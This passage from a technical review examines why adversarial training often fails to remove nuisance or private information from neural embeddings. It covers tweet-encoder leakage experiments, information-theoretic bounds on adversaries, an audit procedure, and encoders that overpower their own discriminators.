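Without gradient reversal, the system completed two fewer tasks out of 90, a drop well within what chance would produce, though Kang and colleagues describe it as small but consistent. The version without reversal did worse in two of the nine conditions, better in one and equally well in six. On a real robot, the full system completed 26 of 27 tasks and the control network alone completed 16, but Kang and colleagues didn't test the version without reversal there, so this difference can't be attributed to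 the adversaries.

Kang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence with a probe, which measured how much better each outcome could be predicted from its intended vector than from the other one. Gradient reversal widened this gap for both outcomes, which shows that the vectors became more specialised. Leakage may not have fallen, though, because the gap would also grow if the intended vector improved and the other stayed the same. The adversaries had little influence, with a weight of 0.001 in the training objective, compared with 1 for each of the two main predictions.

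### Hallucination in vision-language models

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, use an adversary on models that answer questions about images. Such models sometimes hallucinate, for example by describing a tennis racket that is not in the picture. The method takes the vector x that the model computes at one of its layers just before answering, and labels it according to whether the answer was correct. It then learns a direction v of length 1 and splits x into two parts:

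projection = (x · v) v, and residual = x − (x · v) v.

One classifier learns to predict whether the answer was correct from the projection of x onto v. An adversary learns to predict the same label from the residual, and gradient reversal adjusts v to make the adversary fail. This is meant to put everything related to hallucination along v. When the model answers a new question, the method computes one version of x with less of v and another with more, then favours words that are more likely with the first version than with the second.

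On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 89.0% to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 84.1% to 91.4% for InternVL3-8B. Comparing the two versions more than doubles the time each answer takes. Just subtracting the direction increases answer time by only 10% and achieves well over half of the improvement.

An older method with no adversary, which uses the average difference between two groups of vectors, reached 88.3%, 91.5% and 85.4% on the same three models, but it differs in other respects too, so it doesn't isolate the adversary's effect. A cleaner comparison sets the adversary's weight λ to zero and keeps everything else the same. Cheng and colleagues report that this lowers scores on POPE and on AMBER, another hallucination test. On MMStar, a test of general visual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL scored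 about 59.2 with little or no adversarial pressure, compared with 58.9 for the unmodified model and 63.0 for the full method. That would be a substantial contribution from the adversary, although the paper's appendix describes the effect of λ on general abilities as negligible.

The two parts of x are always at right angles, but they can still be dependent. If x = (s, s) and v points along the first axis, the projection is (s, 0) and the residual is (0, s), so each can be computed exactly from the other. The separation therefore has to come from adversarial training, which can only choose which single direction to remove because the vision-language model is frozen. If wrong answers produced more widely scattered vectors than correct ones along two perpendicular directions, removing either direction would leave the difference in scatter along the other, and a non-linear classifier could still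 use it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't guarantee that the residual is independent of the label. They report no probe on the residual like the one Dombrowski and colleagues use on their identity embedding. Their results therefore show that v is a useful direction for steering the model, but not how much information about hallucination remains outside v.

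## How does information leak past an adversary that seems to have lost?

In the experiments on chairs, digits and speech, probes recovered nuisance information that training had left in e1. But Jaiswal and colleagues' probe had more layers than the disentanglers, and it predicted labels, while the disentanglers predicted embeddings. The probe may have succeeded only because the disentanglers were too small or predicted a different target. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets rule out both explanations, because their probe had the same architecture, target and data as the adversary.

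### Race, gender and age in tweets

The experiments used two collections of tweets. The first has 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, half in African-American English and half in Standard American English, with dialect standing in for the author's race. An earlier project had guessed these labels from the author's location and the words in the tweet, so race is unusually easy to predict from the wording. The second has 160,000 training tweets, labeled with the author's gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over), which annotators had worked out from LinkedIn profiles.

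The encoder learned one of two tasks. For the sentiment task, Elazar and Goldberg collected tweets with a happy or unhappy emoji, deleted the emoji and trained the network to predict whether it had been happy or unhappy. For the mention task, they deleted the names of other users and trained the network to predict whether a tweet had contained any. They balanced the data so that a blind guess was right 50% of the time for every task and every attribute.

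The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary, and the final summary was the embedding. The predictor and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units, and gradient reversal trained the encoder against the adversary. The probe was then trained on the embeddings of the same training tweets, which is the hardest setting for a probe because the adversary had also been trained on them.

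| Task | Attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in all four cases. The probe's margin over chance fell by 59% for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16% for gender.

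In the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0%, seven points below the probe, but the paper's table gives the gap as 5.0. The table probably measures distance from chance in either direction, so 49% counts the same as 51%. The two scores are equally informative because reversing the answers of an adversary that is right 49% of the time makes it right 51% of the time.

The probe did even better, at 59.7%, with another 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. But the information also remained in the training tweets, which the adversary had trained on dozens of times. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and the accuracies ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention task. The leak therefore can't be explained by overfitting, in which the encoder would have removed the information completely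 from the training tweets but not from new ones.

Elazar and Goldberg also looked for the source of the leak by repeating the experiment ten times with different random starts, which gave ten encoders and ten probes. At least nine of the probes correctly labelled each of 776 test tweets. If each probe had been right 56% of the time independently of the others, I would expect about 270 such tweets. The leak therefore seems to depend on particular features of the text that survive in one encoder after another. The consistently classified tweets contained rarer words than the tweets that split the probes evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that a rare word with a strong link to one group appears too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise it.

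### Wider, heavier and more numerous adversaries

The obvious remedy is a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, larger weights λ on the adversary's gradient, and several adversaries at once, each with its own random start, hoping they would find different clues. The probe kept its 300 units throughout. The table shows the probe's accuracy, with the best result for each kind of change.

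| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best of five wider adversaries | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best heavier weight | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No change to the adversary worked best in every case, even though picking the best result afterwards makes the wider and more heavily weighted adversaries look better than they are. For age, an adversary with 500 units gave the lowest leakage of the five widths, but with 5,000 units the probe reached 60.2%, slightly more than with no adversary. The heaviest weight, λ = 5, reduced the leakage of age most but also lowered accuracy on the mention task from 74.7% to 69.0%. In the sentiment task, the same weight stopped the network from learning anything. With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first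 five passes through the data, and with ten it never rose.

Several other changes brought no further improvement: restarting the adversary at intervals, training it for a while before the encoder began training against it, adding hidden layers, and applying dropout to the embedding. Combining the successful changes did not help either.

In a more realistic version of the sentiment task, one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The probe was trained and tested on balanced tweets, so it could not score well just by detecting sentiment. It recovered race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Wider adversaries made the leak worse (63.8% to 69.4%), as did larger weights (62.0% to 68.2%, except at λ = 5, which again prevented learning). Using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy to 58.6%, but using two raised it to 70.8%.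 The figures are so erratic that some of these differences are probably variation between runs, which the tables do not report.

### An adversary measures a lower bound

There is a mathematical reason for distrusting the adversary's score, and it applies however the encoder was trained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, give a short proof for methods that hide private attributes. Let z be the attribute and e the embedding. Write p(z | e) for the true probability of each value of z given the embedding, also known as the posterior, and q(z | e) for the probability that the adversary assigns. The adversary's expected loss is

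L = −E[log q(z | e)].

If we add and subtract log p(z | e) inside the expectation, the loss splits into two parts:

An adversary that predicts a latent factor z from an embedding e has expected cross-entropy loss L = H(z | e) + E[KL(p ‖ q)], where p(z | e) is the true conditional distribution, q(z | e) is the adversary's prediction, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z | e) log [ p(z | e) / q(z | e) ]. The loss can therefore be high because q is a poor approximation of p, even when e still contains information about z.

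The sum runs over the values of z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Since mutual information is H(z) − H(z | e), it follows that

I(e; z) = [H(z) − L] + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The term in brackets is the information the adversary has measured, which is how far its loss falls below that of the best constant guess. The true information is larger by exactly the expected divergence.

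If an attribute has two equally common values, and half of the embeddings imply a 90% probability of the first value while the other half imply a 10% probability of it, then the embedding carries 0.53 bits of information about the attribute, whatever the adversary does.

| Adversary's probabilities for the two halves | Loss | Measured information | Missed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 |
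| 60% and 40% | 0.80 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| 40% and 60% | 1.26 bits | −0.26 bits | 0.79 bits |

The encoder trains to raise L, but L doesn't distinguish between the two ways of doing so. Raising H(z | e) removes information about z from the embedding, while raising the divergence only makes the adversary's predictions worse and can amount to actively hiding that information.

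Chen and colleagues describe the information left after training as potentially unbounded, which is true for two continuous embeddings but too strong for a label. An embedding can't reveal more than H(z) about a label z, which is one bit in this example.

### New attackers against old protection

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap on Motion Sense, which contains accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of 24 people doing everyday activities. Six existing methods each trained a network to alter the recordings so that a classifier could still recognise the activity but an adversary could not recognise the person or their gender. An attacker then passed recordings with known labels through each finished network and trained a new classifier on the altered versions.

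| Method | Gender, training adversary | Gender, new classifier | Person, training adversary | Person, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 62.8% | 82.8% | 11.7% | 37.5% |
| GAP | 57.0% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 48.1% |
| MSDA | 57.0% | 83.8% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| BDQ | 64.5% | 79.9% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| PPDAR | 56.9% | 83.9% | 6.1% | 48.3% |
| MaSS | 57.5% | 83.7% | 6.4% | 48.4% |

Always guessing the most common answer scores 57.0% for gender and 5.3% for identity. The adversaries trained with GAP and PPDAR did no better than this on gender, suggesting perfect protection. However, a new classifier recognized gender about 83% of the time, compared with 98.0% on unaltered recordings. The training adversary's score also did not help rank the methods, because BDQ looked worst for gender by that measure but leaked least.

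When the protecting network learned from only half of the training data and the attacker used all of it, the new classifiers reached 83.3% to 85.5% for gender. This is only a little higher than without the extra data, so the extra data did not explain the attack's success. These gaps are much larger than those in the tweets, but the attacker did not have to copy the adversary's design, so differences in architecture may partly explain them.

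Chen and colleagues' own method, PASS, has no adversary. It replaces each recording with one drawn at random from a pool of 4,096 others, and a network learns which replacements to favour. An output with 4,096 possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, so

I(output; gender) = H(output) − H(output | gender) ≤ 12 − H(output | gender).

Training raises H(output | gender), which lowers an upper bound on the leak, whereas an adversary measures only a lower bound. The same attack on the new classifier identified gender 57.0% of the time and the person 4.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifier still recognised the activity 96.8% of the time, more often than any of the six rivals did. The attack's scores, like any probe's, are only lower bounds on the leak, but the upper bound gives an independent reason to believe them.

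### From a label to an embedding

The tweets and the motion recordings both involve labelled attributes, while a disentangler predicts an embedding. The bound still holds. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, set out the version for continuous variables, which in the present notation reads

I(e1; e2) = h(e2) + E[log q(e2 | e1)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

Here h(e2) is the differential entropy of e2, the continuous counterpart of H, and p and q are now the true and predicted distributions of e2 given e1. If we treat Dis1's guess as the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, −log q is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant, so a lower error gives a higher bound. The bound computed from the adversary's error again omits the divergence.

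For a balanced two-way label, H(z) is one bit, so we can convert the adversary's loss into bits. We usually can't do this when the adversary predicts e2, since we don't know h(e2), and it changes during training because the encoder produces e2. Poole and colleagues point out that we can still compare different sources of information about the same variable when its entropy is unknown. Similarly, two probes that predict the same frozen e2 share the same h(e2), so the one with the higher average log q gives the higher bound.

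The percentages from the tweets do not apply to disentanglers. A disentangler has to predict dozens of numbers instead of one yes-or-no answer, and both its input and its target change as the encoder learns. I expect these differences to make leakage more likely, but confirming that would require a comparison like the one for tweets, using probes and disentanglers of identical design.

### Four causes of leakage

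The gap between true and measured information has several possible causes, and they call for different remedies. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to separate them. They choose a family of predictors, such as all networks of a certain architecture, and ask how much the best member of the family could learn. If L* is the lowest loss that any member can reach, the usable information about a label is H(z) − L*. The adversary's shortfall then splits in two:

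E[KL(p ‖ q)] = (L − L*) + (L* − H(z | e)).

L − L* arises because training has not found the best member of the family, and the rest arises because even that member is not good enough.

An adversary can miss information because it has too little capacity to extract it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. The kind of adversary matters as well as its size. Using three collections of personal records, Xu and colleagues trained representations against one family of neural networks and attacked them with others. The protection usually worked best against the family used in training and failed against different ones.

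A probe with more capacity does not always reveal more leakage. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) splits an embedding of celebrity photographs into one part for attributes, such as a smile, and another for identity, and trains adversaries to predict each part's labels from the other part. A probe identified people from the attribute part with an accuracy of 0.007, and a probe with about twice the capacity reached only 0.009. Random guessing among the 10,177 people would have an accuracy of about 0.0001, so even the smaller probe detected a leak.

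Information can also leak when an adversary has enough units but gets too few training updates to use them. Jaiswal and colleagues' limit of five disentangler updates per encoder update carries this risk.

The encoder can also keep changing how it stores an attribute while the adversary is learning to predict it. Suppose the encoder stores the attribute as the sign of one coordinate, and the adversary learns that positive means the first group. If the encoder then flips the sign, the adversary is wrong every time until it relearns the rule, and the encoder can flip the sign again. The adversary's accuracy, averaged over this cycle, could be 50% even though the embedding reveals the attribute perfectly throughout.

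Too little adversary training and an encoder that keeps changing both contribute to L − L*, and a probe doesn't show how much each contributes. Testing the final adversary on saved copies of the encoder could help separate them. If the adversary predicts well from the embeddings of a slightly earlier encoder but fails on the current ones, the encoder has changed since the adversary learned to predict from it. If it fails on both, it probably never learned how to predict one embedding from the other.

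The last cause is a loss that doesn't measure the dependence, as with squared error when only the spread of e2 changes with e1. In Xu and colleagues' terms, this is a lack of capacity, but adding layers can't fix it because the disentangler can choose only the mean of its normal distribution, not its shape. For linear predictors of this kind, Xu and colleagues show that usable information is R² times the total variance of the target, which reflects only predictable changes in the mean.

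For the tweets, the probe had the same architecture and loss as the adversary, so it didn't do better because of greater capacity or a loss that could detect more. The remaining explanations are that the adversary trained too little or that the encoder kept changing as it trained. Restarting the adversary and giving it a head start both failed to help, which suggests that neither problem has an easy fix.

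*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* instead blames the leakage it found on limited adversary capacity or a correlation between age and the attributes being hidden. Its network predicts the age of mice from gene activity. A logistic regression recovered attributes, including the dataset a sample came from, after the adversary had seemed to fail. Stronger adversarial pressure mostly reduced this leakage, though not steadily. I doubt that limited capacity was the cause, because logistic regression is about the simplest classifier there is. A correlation with age could explain why the encoder kept the information, but not why the adversary failed to find it.

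### How to audit a pair of embeddings

A useful audit has to search for leakage with tools that the encoder has never trained against. For e1 and e2, it could run as follows:

1. **Freeze the encoder.** Discard the disentanglers, encode every input once and save the results. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that a large coordinate can't dominate the squared error.

2. **Hold out data.** Use one part of the data to train the probes, another to choose their settings and a third for the final score. The encoder should not have seen any of the three, since the probe of the tweets found more in new text. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an audit of audio representations, tests whether a classifier can identify speakers from utterances that it did not hear in training.

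3. **Train new probes of several sizes.** Start with a linear probe, add one with the disentanglers' architecture, and then add wider and deeper ones. A linear probe alone is not enough, and *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which audits representations of clinical text, adds a non-linear probe for this reason. Train each probe until its score on the second part of the data stops improving. More effort usually finds more, but *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that a large probe with a long training run can overfit when little signal remains.

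4. **Test both directions.** Predict e2 from e1 and e1 from e2. Mutual information is the same either way, but *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information is not. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Add a shuffled-pair discriminator to look for dependence that squared error misses. If labels exist, also predict the nuisance factor from e1 and the target from e2.

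5. **Measure chance.** Train the same probes on mismatched pairs of e1 and e2, which contain no real dependence, and compare the scores. For labels in unequal groups, use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, so that always naming the largest group earns no credit.

6. **Repeat with several seeds.** Retrain the encoder from different random starts, and retrain the probes for each one. Report the spread as well as the average.

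The chance level should account for what the target itself reveals about the nuisance factor. In another experiment, Klein and Nabi trained an embedding to identify which of 20 broad groups a CIFAR-100 picture belonged to, while hiding which of the 100 classes it showed. The embedding predicted the group with 82% accuracy and the class with 16%, which they compare with a chance level of 1%. But each group contains only five classes, so naming the right group 82% of the time and then picking one of its classes at random would give the right class about 16% of the time. The result therefore shows no leakage beyond what the task requires.

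The size of the test set limits how small a leak the audit can detect. For a balanced two-way label and n test examples, the standard error of a chance-level score is 0.5/√n. This is half a percentage point with 10,000 tweets, but it would be 3.5 points with 200, and the probe's six-point lead could then easily be luck.

Variation between training runs can be larger still. Chen and colleagues report that the new classifier identified the person with 31.9% accuracy under the BDQ method, plus or minus 12.8 points over three seeds, compared with a spread of only 0.3 points for GAP. A single run could have made BDQ look far safer than GAP or almost as leaky.

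## Can the encoder learn to fool its own adversary?

The experiments with tweets left two likely explanations for leakage: the adversary had trained too little, or the encoder had kept changing while the adversary learned. A comparison by Esser and colleagues narrows these down. They trained two identical classifiers to detect dependence between two embeddings, but passed gradients from only one to the encoder. That classifier ended up detecting little dependence, while the other still detected a great deal. Both trained on the same embeddings from the same changing encoder, so the encoder must have changed in ways that defeated the first classifier in particular. Esser and colleagues call this overpowering.

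### Pose and appearance

The aim was to draw one person or object in the pose of another. One encoder computes an appearance embedding from a picture, and a second encoder computes a pose embedding from another picture of the same person or object, such as a later frame of a video. A decoder reconstructs the second picture from the two embeddings. This requires no pose labels. However, the pose encoder receives the same picture that the decoder must reconstruct, so it can encode the whole picture, including appearance, in the pose embedding, and the decoder can ignore the appearance embedding.

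To rule this out, Esser and colleagues require the mutual information between the embeddings to stay below 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits. They estimate it with a discriminator, T, that learns to tell true pairs of embeddings from shuffled ones. If T were optimal, its average score on true pairs, I_T, would equal the mutual information. When I_T exceeds the limit, a penalty on it grows, and the penalty's gradient passes through T to the pose encoder. The appearance encoder and the decoder train only on reconstruction.

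The second classifier, T', has the same architecture and task as T, and its average score gives a second estimate, I_T'. When T was the only safeguard, I_T was low, which suggested that the separation had succeeded, but I_T' was high. A separate decoder, trained to draw from the pose embedding alone, reproduced the complete appearance, which confirmed the second estimate.

Suppose, for example, that the pose embedding stores the colour of a shirt in two coordinates, and T compares only the first of them with the appearance embedding. The gradient through T is zero for the second coordinate, so the encoder learns to scramble the colour in the first and leaves it in the second. I_T falls to zero although the colour is still there. By the time T has learned to use the second coordinate, the encoder may have moved the colour elsewhere. T' started from different random weights, so it may rely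 on different coordinates, and nothing in the training removes the colour from those.

Researchers had already seen a similar gap in text. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) examined a system that rewrites sentences in another style, using an encoder trained to hide each sentence's sentiment from a discriminator. The discriminator did poorly during training, but a new classifier with the same design, trained afterwards on the encoder's output, recovered the sentiment easily. That classifier had the advantage of training on a finished encoder, which T' does not have.

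### Adversarial examples inside the network

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard way to make one is to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and use it to change them. An encoder that learns to fool T uses the same kind of gradient, but with respect to the embedding instead of the image.

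The encoder has more freedom than someone altering an image to fool a classifier. Changes to an image usually have to be small, so that it looks the same to a person. An embedding only has to be usable by the decoder, which trains together with the encoder and can adapt to a new way of storing the appearance. The encoder also changes its own weights, which alters the embeddings of all pictures at once. But T can keep learning, unlike the finished classifiers that most attacks on images target.

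Adversarial examples can also be used to test for leakage. *Understanding Pose and Appearance Disentanglement in 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2023) examined networks that estimate a person's joint positions from a pose embedding. It used a separate image generator with its own appearance vector, and adjusted only that vector until the estimated pose changed as much as possible. Small changes in appearance led to wrong poses in every framework tested, so none of the pose embeddings was fully independent of appearance.

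The attack needed the smallest changes to succeed against DRNet, which trains its pose encoder against a classifier that predicts whether two pose embeddings come from the same video. *Understanding Pose and Appearance Disentanglement in 3D Human Pose Estimation* infers from this that DRNet's pose embeddings contain more appearance information than the others. This inference is weaker than the main finding because the attack searches for the most harmful changes, which may be very rare in ordinary pictures. It therefore measures how sensitive an embedding is to appearance rather than how much appearance information it usually carries.

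### Compression as a second safeguard

Esser and colleagues kept T but added a penalty that limits how much information of any kind the pose embedding can carry. The pose encoder outputs a mean vector m, and the embedding is m plus random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which equals ½‖m‖². If m is always zero, the embedding is pure noise and the penalty is zero.

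To store anything, the encoder has to move m far enough from zero for the decoder to distinguish the signal from the noise. Suppose one coordinate records whether a person is facing left or right. With means of −1 and 1, its sign is correct 84% of the time, and the penalty is 0.5 nats. Moving the means to −3 and 3 raises the accuracy to 99.9% and the penalty to 4.5 nats.

The average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between the pose embedding and the picture, and therefore also on the mutual information between the pose and appearance embeddings. But the bound can be very loose. The penalty for reliably storing a two-way choice is 4.5 nats, while the choice carries at most 0.69 nats of information, and none of that information has to be about appearance.

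A mild penalty can still remove mostly the right information. The pose encoder can drop the appearance without making the reconstruction much worse, because the decoder can get it from the other embedding. The decoder has no other source for the pose, so dropping that would make the reconstruction worse. As the penalty grows, however, the encoder also drops details of the pose if keeping them would add more to the penalty than it would take off the reconstruction error.

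The difficulty is to choose the weight γ on this penalty. The method adjusts γ after every training step, using the gap between the two estimates:

γ_new = max{0, γ_old + l (I_T' − I_T − b)}.

Here l sets how fast γ changes, and b is a constant that pulls γ back towards zero. Both were 0.01 in all experiments. A large gap means the encoder has overpowered T, so γ rises. When the two estimates agree, γ falls slowly.

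The following numbers are made up, and real estimates would change much less from one step to the next:

| Step | I_T | I_T' | Gap minus b | Change in γ | New γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 1.20 | +0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | +0.0080 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.0199 |

In the first two steps, T' estimates much more dependence than T, so the compression gets stronger. In the third, the estimates agree and the compression eases very slightly. The compression strengthens much faster than it eases. If the gap stayed at its step 1 value, γ would reach 1 in 84 steps, but with no gap it would take 10,000 steps to fall from 1 back to zero. Training lasted 100,000 steps, so the compression had time to ease, but if the encoder briefly overpowered its adversary, the effect on the compression would last a long time.

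### Why T' sends no gradients

The classifier T' detects the leak, but its gradients aren't used to remove it, because an encoder trained against T' as well would learn to make both classifiers fail. I_T' would fall along with I_T, the gap would close, and γ would drop to zero while the appearance stayed in the pose embedding. Adding more adversaries of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, as Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets showed.

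T' influences the encoder only through γ, which is a single number. A gradient through T' would give a direction for every coordinate of the pose embedding, and the encoder could use those directions to hide the appearance from T'. A higher γ only increases the penalty for storing information of any kind.

One could test a pair of disentanglers with the same precaution, by training a copy of Dis1 that also predicts e2 from e1 but never sends gradients to the encoder. Both networks predict the same vector, so their squared errors are comparable, and a consistently lower error for the copy would show that the encoder had overpowered Dis1. The copy takes little extra computation and would reveal overpowering during training instead of afterwards.

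### Five versions of the method

Esser and colleagues compared five versions, each with a limit of 0.125 nats. In the compression-only version, γ rises whenever I_T' is above the limit, and T is not used.

| Version | Gradients from T | Weight γ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression only | No | Set by I_T' alone | Blurry pictures, inaccurate poses |
| Adversary only | Yes | 0 | Low I_T but high I_T'; transfer to a new pose fails |
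| No pull towards zero | Yes | Set by the gap, with b = 0 | Same problems as compression only |
| Fixed compression | Yes | Always 1 | Better than adversary only, but transfer still fails |
| Full method | Yes | Set by the gap, with b = 0.01 | Separate embeddings and accurate poses |

Of the versions that could enforce the limit, the full method had the lowest reconstruction error. The result for b = 0 shows that this small constant matters a lot. Without it, γ doesn't fall when the two estimates agree, so each episode of overpowering adds compression that later training seldom removes. The limit is then enforced mostly by compression, and T's more selective gradients have little effect.

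A fixed weight of 1 was evidently too small here. A larger fixed weight might have worked, but someone would have to retune it for every image dataset, and it would apply even when T didn't need it.

### Drawing one person in another's pose

The clearest measurements come from photographs of people. Market-1501 contains pedestrians photographed by surveillance cameras, and DeepFashion contains people modelling clothes. Esser and colleagues generated new pictures and used an existing re-identification network to check whether they still showed the right person. The network ranks real photographs by their similarity to the generated one. The score, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when photographs of the right person rank near the top, up to a maximum of 100%.

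They tested each method on reconstruction, where the pose and appearance come from pictures of the same person, and on transfer, where they come from pictures of different people. VUNet, an earlier method from the same group, takes joint positions from a pose detector instead of learning its pose representation.

| Collection | Method | Reconstruction | Transfer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
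| Market-1501 | VUNet | 25.3% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Market-1501 | Without compression | 34.8% | 6.6% | 81% |
| Market-1501 | Full method | 30.2% | 25.4% | 16% |
| DeepFashion | VUNet | 21.3% | 14.6% | 31% |
| DeepFashion | Without compression | 37.4% | 10.5% | 72% |
| DeepFashion | Full method | 52.9% | 47.1% | 11% |

The drop in the re-identification score on transfer reveals that appearance information has leaked into the pose embedding. In reconstruction, that information belongs to the right person, so it helps the decoder or at least does no harm. In transfer, the pose comes from a different person, so a decoder that has learned to take the clothes from the pose embedding will draw that person's clothes, and the score falls sharply.

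On Market-1501, the version without compression had the best reconstruction score of the three and the worst transfer score. Part of its reconstruction lead probably came from the leak, so the fall from 34.8% to 30.2% with compression isn't necessarily a loss of quality.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Transfer requires the decoder to draw combinations of person and pose that were not in its training data, which is harder even without leakage. But the full method faces the same difficulty and lost only 11% to 16% of its score. Joint positions can also carry some information about appearance. Esser and colleagues note that shoulder width hints at gender, and that VUNet made men look more feminine when it drew them in poses taken from women.

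Compression did little damage to the pose, at least by a coarse measure. A pose detector located the joints in the generated picture and in the picture that supplied the pose, and the score was the average distance between matching joints as a share of the image width. On transfer, compression changed this distance from 25.3% to 24.7% on Market-1501 and from 7.4% to 6.8% on DeepFashion. VUNet did better, with 17.5% and 1.9%. The measure suits VUNet because it receives joint positions as input, but the gap on DeepFashion is large enough to suggest that the learned pose embedding is less precise.

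### What the second classifier can miss

T' has the same limits as any other probe, so it will usually underestimate the information. But I_T' is not a guaranteed lower bound, because adding a constant to every score raises the average. Subtracting the logarithm of the average of e^T' over shuffled pairs would make it a lower bound.

A more serious weakness is that γ depends on the gap between the two estimates, not their size. If the embeddings shared 1 nat of information but both classifiers detected only 0.05, the gap would be zero and γ would fall. This could happen if the dependence were too complicated for the classifiers' common architecture, or if a way of hiding information from T also worked against T', just as images altered to fool one classifier often fool others. The large gaps in these experiments show that T' wasn't fooled as much as T, but a small gap can't show that nothing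 leaks. Giving T' a different architecture from T would make it less likely that both miss the same information.

T' can also err in the other direction, by detecting a leak that doesn't exist. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that sufficiently complex functions can make independent variables seem dependent in a finite sample. If T' overfitted in this way and T did not, γ would rise and the encoder would discard details of the pose for no benefit.

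### Later evidence for and against overpowering

Recent experiments confirm that adversarial training often leaves information behind, though few of them isolate the cause as T and T' do. In *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, Hafsati and Loughzali (2026) trained a network to predict when a listener in a meeting will make a short sound such as "mm-hm", so that a robot could make such sounds at the right moments. The network did worse for people it had not heard in training, so Hafsati and Loughzali used gradient reversal against an adversary that identified which of 146 people was the listener.

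A new probe afterwards identified the listener with 55.1% accuracy, compared with 69.9% without the adversary and about 0.7% by chance. Hafsati and Loughzali report that stronger removal consistently made the predictions worse, and conclude that a listener's identity is entangled with useful cues. But the main score for new listeners stayed between 0.733 and 0.739 at every strength they tried, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. That range is barely wider than the variation between training runs, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

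Chen and colleagues see the leaks in their motion recordings as part of a wider pattern that also appears in research on adversarial examples, where defences that withstand the attack used in training often fail against a new one. An encoder overpowering its adversary could explain such failures, but so could a weak training adversary. Leakage also occurs without an adversary. Akbari and colleagues tested AdS, which uses an adversary, and FaRM, which does not. Both methods retrain a language model to hide attributes such as gender, but non-linear classifiers could still partly recover the attributes after either one.

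In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a new attacker gained little. An image generator can redraw much of a photograph from the features that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, computes from it. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small network to alter the features so that one such generator, with frozen weights, would produce poor copies, while a classifier could still recognise the type of scene. A frozen adversary should be especially easy to fool, since its weights don't change as the network learns.

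They then trained a new generator on the altered features. They measured how close the copies came to the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher number of decibels means a smaller squared error. A generator trained and tested on the original features scored 13.58 dB. On the altered features, the frozen generator scored 10.62 dB and the new one 11.04 dB. The protection therefore roughly doubled the squared error, and retraining reduced it by only about 9%.

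Athanasiou and colleagues conclude that the protection removes information instead of just fooling one attacker, but another of their results makes this less certain. A plain convolutional decoder, which uses no image generator, scored 14.40 on the original features and 13.77 on the altered ones, so its squared error rose by only about 16%. Blurry copies can score well on this measure, and a measure closer to human judgement showed a clearer decline. Even so, the decoder reproduced the original pixels more accurately from protected features than the image generator did from unprotected ones. The altering network also outputs as many numbers as it receives and adds no noise, so nothing in its design forces it to destroy information.

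## Why is the training unstable, and what steadies it?

Ordinary training lowers one fixed loss, so a small enough step makes progress. In adversarial training, each network follows the gradient of a loss that the other network's next step will change. The networks can therefore circle a solution or move away from it, even when their gradients are exact.

### A game that never settles

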